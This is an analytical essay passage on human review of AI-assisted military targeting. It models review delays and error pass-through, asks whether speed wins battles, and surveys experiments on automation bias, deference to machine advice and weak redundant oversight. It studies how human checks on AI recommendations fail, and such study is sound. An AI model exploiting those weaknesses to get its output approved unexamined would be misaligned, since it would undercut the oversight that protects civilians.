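One reviewer takes a minute per case on average and so clears 60 an hour. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the reviewer deals with them in order. The average time a case spends at the desk, including the review itself, is then

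mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

With 40 cases an hour, the formula gives a total time per case of 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. With 55, it gives 1/5 of an hour, or 12 minutes. The reviewer still spends only one minute on each case, and the other 11 minutes are waiting. At 60 or more cases an hour, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing, because the reviewer cannot make up the time lost when no cases were waiting.

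| Cases arriving per hour | One reviewer | Two reviewers sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 70 | backlog grows by 10 an hour | 1.5 minutes |
| 110 | backlog grows by 50 an hour | 6.3 minutes |

Increasing the load from 40 cases an hour to 55, or by about a third, quadruples the delay. A headquarters that tests a review step in a quiet week will therefore underestimate the delay in a busy one. Adding just one reviewer of the same rank, who takes cases from the same queue, cuts the delay from 12 minutes to little more than one. If two reviewers each had a separate stream of 55 cases an hour, each case would take 12 minutes. With a shared queue of 110 an hour, each would take about 6, because neither reviewer sits idle while cases are waiting.

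Adding a rank, unlike adding a colleague, lengthens the review. If a captain and then a major must both approve each of the 55 cases, and the captain forwards all of them, the average time is 24 minutes per case. Adding a general who works at the same rate raises it to 36. The staff can recover some of this time by sending the folder to the captain and the major at the same time and waiting for the slower answer, which takes about 17 minutes on average. This requires no more people than sequential review, and the major forms a view without having seen the captain's "confirmed".

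If launchers stay in the open for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, 74 percent of them are still there after a 3-minute delay, but only 30 percent after a 12-minute delay. The cold store is still there after either delay.

Reviewers can also save time by looking less carefully, which makes a headquarters appear efficient if only delay is measured. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds to examine a case properly clears 40 an hour, so if 55 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 15 an hour. Cutting each review to a minute stops the backlog growing. The army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per case if they all worked alone on separate cases, or 36 seconds if two of them had to examine each one.

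### How many wrong targets get through

Now suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A first reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors stops 30 and passes 20. A second reviewer who also catches 60 percent, and whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, stops 12 of those 20, leaving eight wrong targets.

The second review catches far fewer errors if the second reviewer usually goes along with the first. Suppose this happens 80 percent of the time. The second reviewer then examines only 4 of the 20 remaining errors and catches 60 percent of those, which is two or three instead of the 12 that examining all 20 would have caught. About 18 wrong targets remain. The 80 percent is an assumption, but experiments have begun to measure how far people defer to advice. Kahn and colleagues found military cadets less prone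 to misplaced trust than the general public.

A reviewer can also think independently and still miss what the first one missed. Suppose that 10 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that both reviewers consult, and that neither can detect these from the folder. If the first reviewer catches 30 errors, that is three quarters of the other 40. If the second catches three quarters of the detectable errors that are left, between 12 and 13 wrong targets remain instead of eight. A third reviewer with the same folder would reduce the number to between 10 and 11, and adding more reviewers could not bring it below 10. If the second check were instead a drone pass, which a lieutenant could order, and it found 60 percent of errors of every kind, eight wrong targets would remain.

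Even the figure of eight is probably too optimistic, because the errors that survive a first review are likely to be harder to spot than the average error. An equally good second reviewer would therefore catch fewer than 60 percent of them.

Few real error rates are available. In US military testing, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. The tests measured whether the system could tell a truck from a tree, and staff discard many detections before anyone nominates a target, so the 60 percent figure does not mean that 400 of every 1,000 nominations are mistakes. The system has also changed since then, and CSIS describes its performance as dramatically better. The 84 percent figure does not measure how well an analyst catches a machine's error after seeing the machine's label. But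 if 400 nominations in 1,000 really were wrong, the same two independent reviewers would let 64 of them through.

### When another layer is worth having

A reviewer who can say no will sometimes say it to a sound target. A further layer of review pays if

harm averted > value of good strikes refused + value lost to delay.

Suppose each reviewer, when actually examining a case, refuses 5 percent of sound targets. The first reviewer refuses about 48 of the 950 sound targets. An independent second reviewer refuses another 45 and stops 12 wrong strikes. If delay does no harm, the second review is worthwhile as long as preventing one wrong strike is worth more than carrying out about four sound ones.

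A reviewer who defers 80 percent of the time has the same ratio of wrongful refusals to catches, since deferring reduces both equally. But if the extra wait also lets 2 percent of the sound targets escape, the independent layer loses about 62 sound strikes in total, to refusals and delay, for its 12 catches, or roughly five per catch. The deferential layer loses about 27 for its two or three catches, or roughly eleven per catch, because the delay is just as long however carefully the reviewer reads the file.

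This supports a complaint usually made by advocates of speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that when oversight becomes rubber-stamping, the force is slowed to human speed without gaining the safety that was supposed to justify the delay. The article says that a reviewer can catch some obvious errors in a machine's target list but cannot verify the reasoning behind it. Its remedy is to slow the system or narrow its scope until review is meaningful, or else to admit that the machine is in effect deciding and to design the controls accordingly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough.

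For deliberate targets, another check is usually worth the delay. If the general refuses to approve a strike on the cold store on Tuesday, the staff can come back on Thursday with better evidence, so the refusal delays the strike by two days without losing the target. A strike on the wrong building also wastes a missile and leaves the real arms store standing. The long-range missiles that US forces used heavily at the start of the Iran campaign cost around $3.5 million each, according to CSIS.

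For the launcher, the same calculation may favor the opposite choice, because a launcher that escapes may fire on a town or a base, and those deaths count too. The inequality does not specify how to weigh a missed launcher against a dead patient, so people who agree on every number in the model could still disagree about the answer. A commander still has a duty to verify under Article 57, even if the calculation favors skipping the check. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether to add checks beyond that minimum, or which of two feasible checks to make.

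### Whether speed decides battles

American commanders tend to treat faster targeting as a good in itself. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day* quotes Brigadier General John Cogbill of US Central Command as saying that "shortening kill chains is universally good". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Admiral Cooper, the head of the command, said that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The reasoning, according to Klare, is that quickly selecting and reselecting targets lets US forces disable Iran's capabilities and keep it from rebuilding them.

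There is some evidence that approving strikes faster can reduce later enemy fire, because launchers destroyed early can't be used again. Iran's missile and drone launches fell sharply after the first four days, and the Israeli military reported that it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. But CSIS suggests that strikes on Iran's leaders may have disrupted its command and that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline was due to faster approval rather than the number of aircraft or the years of preparation.

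The Cipher Brief's article argues more generally that if an opponent lets machines decide while one's own side waits for people, the opponent can act many times before that side first responds. Its best evidence comes from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack using it dropped below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes a week to approve a repair therefore has a serious problem. The article rightly treats physical attacks as a harder case. Software can attack a network as soon as it finds a flaw, whereas an aircraft has to fly to its target. American B-2 bombers made a 37-hour round trip to Iran, and the outward flight alone gave staff more than half a day to recheck a fixed target. A warship with a missile approaching is much closer to the computer security case, because waiting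 for a superior could mean losing the ship.

Faster target selection is also worth little when something else limits the number of strikes. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, but US forces in Iran averaged about 340. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and early on the command was probably rationing its expensive missiles. An officer who spent an extra 20 minutes reviewing a fixed target during those weeks would probably not have reduced the number of strikes.

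Hitting more targets also doesn't necessarily win the war. Bateman and Manson discuss the Pentagon's past habit of treating numbers such as body counts as evidence of victory, and Manson points out that those who start wars they expect to be short often end up in longer ones. After about three months, the Pentagon had reportedly drawn up a new list of targets in Iran that included hardened underground sites and dispersed mobile launchers (The EurAsian Times, *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”*, 2026). The fast campaign had dealt with the easier targets first. Speed could still help against the mobile launchers once somebody finds them, but it matters less against an underground factory, which can't move.

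Cogbill's "universally" therefore seems too strong. Speed matters a great deal against targets that move or shoot back, but little against a building, where it may do harm by leaving less time for a second look. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Stewart and Hinds, advisers to the Red Cross, list tempo among the advertised benefits of military AI that need critical examination because of how they may affect civilians.

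### When slowness limited the destruction

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, is more worried about strikes on lawful targets than about strikes on the wrong ones. In an argument developed with Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky notes that the law of war forbids some attacks and permits others but never obliges an army to attack every lawful target. In practice, armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process everything they were allowed to hit. A human staff might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day. If an army can strike nearly everything the law permits, it can cause far more destruction than before without breaking any rule.

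Israel's experience fits the first half of this argument, since the slow production of targets does seem to have been a real limit. The Economist recounts that during the 34-day war in Lebanon in 2006, generals complained that "The bank has run out of targets". Airwars cites a report by the magazine +972 that, at rates of 100 to 200 targets a day, the Israeli air force used to run out of targets of military value, until an AI system began to supply targets faster. Before October 2023, air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day.

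It is less certain that removing the limit caused the destruction that followed. An army determined to keep bombing may lower its standards when good targets run out, and then a shortage of targets would protect nobody. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory and leaves open whether armies without such software would have destroyed much less in a bitter urban war. The Iran campaign also complicates the argument, since its pace dropped after the first days partly because staff could not develop new targets quickly enough, even with Maven.

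As one response, Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" would be hard to define and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

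Checking folders for errors does not protect against this danger, because every folder may be correct. Somebody has to judge whether the campaign needs the total number of strikes, which is a job more for a commander than for an analyst. Review can also limit the total because it takes time. If every strike requires half an hour's examination by one of 20 officers, each working ten hours a day, the force cannot exceed 400 strikes a day unless it has done some of the checking beforehand. US forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran after the tenth day, so this limit would have held them back only on the busier days. But a headquarters under pressure could double the limit by giving each folder 15 minutes.

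## Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

The two-reviewer model used a guess of 80 percent for how often the second reviewer simply went along with the first. Researchers have begun to measure a related habit, deferring to a machine, by giving people a military task, showing them a machine's answer and recording what they do with it. Most of these experiments find less deference than critics of military AI feared, though one pair finds a great deal. Some of the reported percentages are less meaningful than they seem.

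### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the earliest and largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Respondents used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer.

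Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would trust it about the right amount. The results fitted this pattern, although the people who knew least showed only slight distrust. The difficulty of the task, a person's general trust in AI, and whether the survey described the adviser as competent also made a difference. However, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so even those counted as knowing a lot were far from experts.

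Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds of either 10 or 7 seconds each. A careful person could check all the features against a guide in the five easier rounds, but one feature was completely hidden in the harder ones. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They analysed mistakes only in the easier rounds, because people had a fair chance of spotting bad advice there.

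Cadets followed wrong machine advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. Each group failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They think military education is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it.

The difference may also have arisen because the cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent right in practice against 52 percent for the civilians. With only two possible answers, the civilians were doing little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the difference remained, so skill at the task is probably not the whole explanation. Timing and selection could also contribute, since the civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots were common, and West Point selects its students as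 well as training them. Knowledge of AI did not predict mistakes in the adjusted comparison, which counts against the earlier theory but may not refute it, because a statistical test for a straight line can miss a curve that rises and then levels off.

### What the percentages count

About half of the rounds behind the 3.9 percent figure probably contained no wrong advice, so the figure does not mean that cadets resisted wrong advice 96 times out of 100.

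The cadets' figure is 20 mistakes in 516 rounds. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved machine advice, which gives about 524 rounds. So the 516 seem to be all the easier rounds with machine advice, whether it was right or wrong. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets made their 20 mistakes in about 258 rounds, an error rate of 7.8 percent. The same correction doubles the civilians' rate to 18 percent.

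Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, controlling for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. It gave 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Simple division gives almost the same figures, so nearly all of the increase comes from the smaller denominator rather than the statistical adjustment. The estimate for cadets is fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

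A headquarters would probably want to know how often a person who is right gives up the right answer because a machine gives a different one. Some of the people who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake, so they had no right answer to give up. The following rates assume that people were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice.

| Rounds included | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Civilians who switched to a wrong answer |
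|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with machine advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only those with wrong advice | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Only those where wrong advice contradicted a right answer | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The last row is a rough estimate, because accuracy under time pressure may differ from accuracy in practice. Even so, the civilians appear much more easily swayed there than in the original 9 percent figure.

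The 45 percent figure is weak evidence that future officers reject good machine advice, mainly because of how Kahn and colleagues measured algorithm aversion. They counted it whenever the machine was right and the person did not switch to its answer. This happened 229 times among the cadets. If about 258 of their rounds had correct advice, then by this measure they rejected it in 89 percent of those rounds. It is far more likely that most of them had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They also report that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but that finding may be largely a result of how they counted.

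### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to the decision about the cold store than a test of identifying aircraft in pictures, where a wrong guess has no consequences. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either a machine or human analysts. The project plan, in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether people would defer more to the machine because it seemed objective, or less because of its limits and the gaps in accountability.

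Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. He complains, with some justification, that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp a machine's advice so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without having been tested. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

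The finding shows which source people prefer, not whether they catch errors. Suppose half of all proposed targets are wrong, and officers approve 80 percent of the analysts' proposals and 70 percent of the machine's. An experiment of this kind would record an aversion to the algorithm, even though the officers would still be approving far too many of the machine's targets. Preferring the human is also not necessarily a mistake. In the 2024 tests of Maven, analysts identified objects correctly more often than the software did, and an officer who knew that would be right to want more evidence before acting on the software's output.

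Being more wary when many civilians may die is also sensible, and the law on precautions roughly requires it. But an officer who distrusts machines only when the estimated harm is high would have had no reason to distrust one at the cold store, where the estimate was low because nobody knew about the clinic.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which trainee officers had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched video clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. The person carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had a text label, correct or incorrect, of the kind that image-recognition software produces, and others had none. Fifty-four trainees took part in August 2024, and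 the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they blurred the footage and repeated the experiment with 27 new participants. The labels still had no significant effect.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people ignore labels when they trust their own eyes, at least in simple situations, and that both the fears and the hopes about such software may be premature. Their statistical model contains a more troubling result. When trainees had a clear view of a figure in military clothing and the label was wrong, they decided correctly 94 percent of the time if the figure held a rifle. If it held a camera, the model's coefficients imply that they did so only about 32 percent of the time, meaning that most shot a person with a camera. They mostly held their fire in the clips with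 a phone, so the camera may have been unusually easy to mistake for a weapon. An accurate label should have helped most with the camera, but it would have raised the rate of correct decisions to only about 35 percent.

With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error in the first round, a correct label could have shifted a close decision by about ten percentage points in either direction, and the margin in the second round is wider. The briefing also covered the limits of AI target recognition, which may have made the trainees more sceptical than soldiers who receive the software without one.

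More senior officers have said what would make them trust a machine, but their answers are weaker evidence of what they would do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. The officers imagined a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. The cases varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, independence from human control and civilian toll.

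On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The civilian toll had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when the toll was highest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers also trusted systems more under international regulation. Lushenko had expected this, partly because broad oversight might spread accountability for civilian deaths. That motive would conflict with the hope that oversight will make clear who is accountable.

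Lushenko takes the results to contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. They do show that these officers have discriminating opinions. But the officers learned from the survey how precise the system was and how many civilians it had killed, and a general with two minutes to review a folder knows neither. An officer can sincerely demand high precision and still approve a machine's recommendation if nothing in the folder suggests that precision is low.

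### Explanations and confidence labels

If officers distrust a bare recommendation, one remedy is to show them the information behind it, as the second Israeli experiment did. A reader who commented under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wrote that participants received three pieces of source data for each strike. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, such features reduced the aversion to machine recommendations and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information even eliminated the gap in how participants treated machine and human intelligence. On either account, the explanations made participants more willing to approve strikes proposed by a machine, relative to those proposed by a human.

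Whether that is an improvement depends on which strikes they approved. A useful explanation raises approval of sound targets and lowers approval of bad ones. One that raises approval of both makes the system more persuasive without improving the review. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to plant errors in the recommendations and count how many the reviewers found with and without the explanation. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and the designs that work best push people to verify the output themselves.

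The cold store shows how a truthful explanation can mislead. The explanation might list three pieces of source data: the night-time trucks, their match with army types and the supply officer's phone. All three are accurate and support the label. The clinic is missing because no sensor was set up to detect it, and an officer who studied the explanation carefully would probably feel more confident than one who saw only the score. A better screen might show the age of the database entry and when somebody last checked who used the building. The officer could use these details to see where the software could be wrong, even though they explain little about why it chose the target.

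Statements about a system's reliability can also influence people's decisions. In the aircraft experiment, the survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made no significant difference to how often cadets changed their answers. The young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7 and 11.4 percent respectively.

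Kahn and colleagues read this as good calibration, because a well-tested system deserves more trust than an untested one. That is true when the description is accurate, but in the experiment chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "well-tested" adviser was no better than the other. The cadets could not have known this and behaved reasonably, but a few words about testing nearly doubled their willingness to change their minds and did not make them more accurate.

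Army officers who respond to evidence of reliability will make good use of accurate error rates, ideally for the kind of target and place they are dealing with. But responding to such evidence also makes them vulnerable to misleading numbers. Anyone who reads the cold store's score of 0.87 as a probability of 87 percent will trust it more than they should, however well trained they are, because the score measures only resemblance.

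### When people gave way

The strongest evidence of deference comes from two experiments by Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner (2024), which Lushenko cites as a warning about trusting machines too much in decisions to kill. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a visual task that left them uncertain, and a robot then commented on their choice. The robot disagreed at random, but people reversed their decision in most of those cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

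This result seems to contradict the West Point result, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine disagreed. A difference remains even in the closest comparison, which is with the last row of the table above, where the rates were roughly 10 percent for cadets and 35 percent for civilians.

| Experiment | What people could go on besides the machine | What the researchers compared | Result |
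|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Their own first answer and a visual guide | Responses to right and wrong advice | Limited deference, less among cadets |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their own uncertain first answer | Decisions before and after the robot disagreed | Most people reversed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | The intelligence on the screen | Machine and human sources | Fewer approvals for the machine |
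| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The scene itself | Correct, incorrect and missing labels | No significant effect |
| Lushenko | A description of the system and its results | Features of the system | Trust varied with precision, control and harm |

The most likely explanation is that people rely on a machine when they cannot check its advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, a doubtful cadet could look at the wing tips again, but participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues had little to recheck. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier work in which people with low confidence in their own ability relied more on AI, even when it performed badly. The results from the Australian camera clips fit this explanation less well, because trainees were often wrong and the label still did not influence them. They may not have felt unsure, or they may have had no attention left to read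 a label while following a moving figure with a crosshair.

High stakes do not seem to guarantee that people will be cautious about a machine's advice. The Israeli participants became warier of the machine as expected civilian harm rose, but the people who deferred to the robot were also deciding, in simulation, whether to kill somebody.

Whether people form a judgement before or after they see the advice probably matters too, but it cannot explain the difference between the aircraft experiment and the robot experiments, since people in both committed themselves before they heard the advice. In the aircraft experiment the screen even reminded them of their first answer. An analyst working through a list of nominations usually has no first answer, because the words "probable munitions store" appear before the video starts. The analyst can then agree without a change of mind, and nobody can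 observe a switch. Experiments in which people judge first may well therefore underestimate how far a label influences someone who sees it first. As a precaution, a headquarters could hide the label until the analyst has written down what the footage shows, which would add perhaps a minute for each target.

### Long use, and a colleague who has already agreed

Nobody in these experiments had worked with the system under test for months, and long use could change the results substantially. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Ten rounds without feedback cannot produce the trust that comes from seeing a system be right again and again. The captain who had seen 57 of 60 proposed munitions stores confirmed is much closer to that level of trust,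 and more captains will have similar experiences as the software improves.

Long use might also erode the skills people need to check a machine's advice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers gradually lose the ability to make hard ethical decisions because software relieves them of those decisions. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same analysts for a year or more and occasionally insert a known error into their queue.

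The workload in the laboratory was light as well. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned them bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course. The Australian session lasted about 20 minutes. Seven seconds is real time pressure, but it differs from the strain of the ninth hour of a shift, with 50 folders waiting and aircraft already in the air. Earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn cite links time pressure to greater reliance on automation, so combat might make people rely more on the machine. It might also make some of them reject any advice they have no time to examine. Without an experiment under similar conditions, either is possible.

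The aircraft experiment also did not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Psychologists distinguish these from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, because participants could not correct an answer unless they had received advice. The missed clinic was an error of omission, because the no-strike list returned no match and people took that as reassurance. Accounts of the Minab school strike similarly describe staff relying on a system to catch errors it did not catch.

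Kahn and colleagues add that an organization's procedures can cause over-reliance even when individual psychology does not. If standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, an officer whose own trust in it is perfectly calibrated will still produce the same bad strikes by following them. Kahn and colleagues propose studying this through experiments with teams.

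A team would also add a superior who reviews a decision that a subordinate has already endorsed, a role that all of these designs omit. In the American and Israeli experiments, the advice came from a machine or from a human. In a targeting chain it usually comes from both, because the software proposes a building and a captain marks it "confirmed". When the folder reaches the general, the machine's guess looks like a trusted officer's judgement. If officers approve strikes more readily on advice from human analysts, as the Israeli participants did, the captain's mark could remove the suspicion that the machine's label alone would have aroused.

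## Why a second reviewer may not overrule: studies of teams, blame and rank

When the cold store folder reaches the general, a machine has already proposed the building and a captain has agreed. The general has the authority to overrule both. Researchers have studied people in roughly this position, though mostly outside the armed forces: students at simulated flight controls, inspectors checking circuit boards for faults, and mock jurors judging doctors who ignored a computer's advice.

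A reviewer may be right to overrule rarely, so a low rate of overrides doesn't by itself show that review has failed. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the US Navy wants F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

### Two people in one cockpit

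The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier led the founding experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes a computer task that resembled flying an airliner. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons at points on a map and watched a set of gauges. An automated aid announced most events and told them what to press. The experimenters told the students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did.

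In a study of 80 students, an automated aid gave no instruction at 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students who never had it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89, so removing it would have been a poor remedy.

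Skitka then tested whether a second person helped. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch the display while solving multiplication problems. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. On average, pairs and individuals missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between them on either measure.

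Two independent observers would have done much better. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, or 31 percent, two people who miss them independently will both miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 of six. Given the number of crews and the spread of their scores, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large, but it could have failed to detect a small benefit.

Co-pilots are only partly comparable to a general, because they watched alongside the pilot instead of reviewing a finished decision, had arithmetic to do, and could correct an error only by speaking up. A parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

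Most of the remedies failed. Students did not do significantly better when they were told that they must check every instruction, or when the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. A short lesson about the errors people make with automation did help. Students who had it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that the lesson reduced only errors of commission, and students still missed as many unannounced events. A general who has taken a course on automation bias might look harder at the score of 0.87 and still not ask about a clinic that isn't on the screen.

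### Checking after a colleague has answered

Later experiments suggest one reason why the second person added so little. People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, people who had a second person monitoring with them cross-checked the automation less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people in pairs who expected to be scored only as a team found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

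These people worked side by side, whereas a target folder moves from desk to desk. Cymek (2024) tested sequential work in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched images for a rare hidden letter, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs found 71 percent when the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Two people searching independently at the solo rate should together find about 64 percent, so sharing the work did not make these pairs less effective.

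In another experiment, the second inspector did see marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek scripted the partner to find every target for three quarters of the session and then miss all nine remaining targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for people who went first. The second inspectors found about three of the nine missed targets, roughly as many as people working alone. They also raised far fewer false alarms than anyone else, which might reflect good judgement or a reluctance to add anything to a reliable colleague's answer.

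This is more encouraging than the cockpit result. A general who catches a third of what the captain missed makes the review worthwhile. But the participants in this experiment had nothing else to do. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people in a simulated chemical plant had three jobs at once, and those whose highly reliable partner checked first substantially reduced their own checking. They did not put the effort they saved into the job that was theirs alone. Workload may explain why the effect was so much larger there, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. A general with twelve folders to review and a river crossing to plan probably works under conditions closer to those in the chemical plant.

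The loss of attention can also be invisible. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that marked nearly 95 percent of the defects correctly. The students uncovered each picture piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Both groups uncovered almost the whole board and said they had worked hard. Yet of the five defects that the robot missed, students who inspected after it found 3.3 on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Those working after the robot seem to have looked at the same places with less attention. A headquarters could not detect this by logging how long each officer keeps a folder open.

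Seeing the same data as the first reviewer did not harm the result in these experiments. Both inspectors in each pair searched the same images, and the pairs still did well because a careful searcher could find every target. The cockpit gauges were also always right. A reviewer of the cold store has no such gauge and would have to spend any extra effort asking what the folder leaves out.

Asking those questions takes more time and effort than agreeing. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns in *The Triage Trap* that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. A general's questions involve far more than clicks. Someone has to find the captain, and the aircraft may lose its slot while everyone waits for an answer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* makes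 the related point that people may defer even to a system that explains itself if checking the explanation takes more time than they have.

### Accountability that people feel

If sharing responsibility makes people careless, holding each person accountable might make them more careful. The evidence is stronger for some ways of doing this than for others.

Leading people to expect feedback on their own performance has worked best. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people in pairs who expected such feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals did. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference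 disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on some pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards and had not controlled which pilots felt accountable, so it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Professionals may already care about their performance, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

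Signing a strike order resembles imposed accountability more than individual feedback. The general knows that someone may ask questions one day, but does not learn whether last month's approvals were right. To provide the individual feedback that worked, a headquarters would have to tell each reviewer how many of their own approvals later turned out to be mistakes. That requires damage assessments good enough to recognise a mistake, and the assessors of the cold store recorded one as a success.

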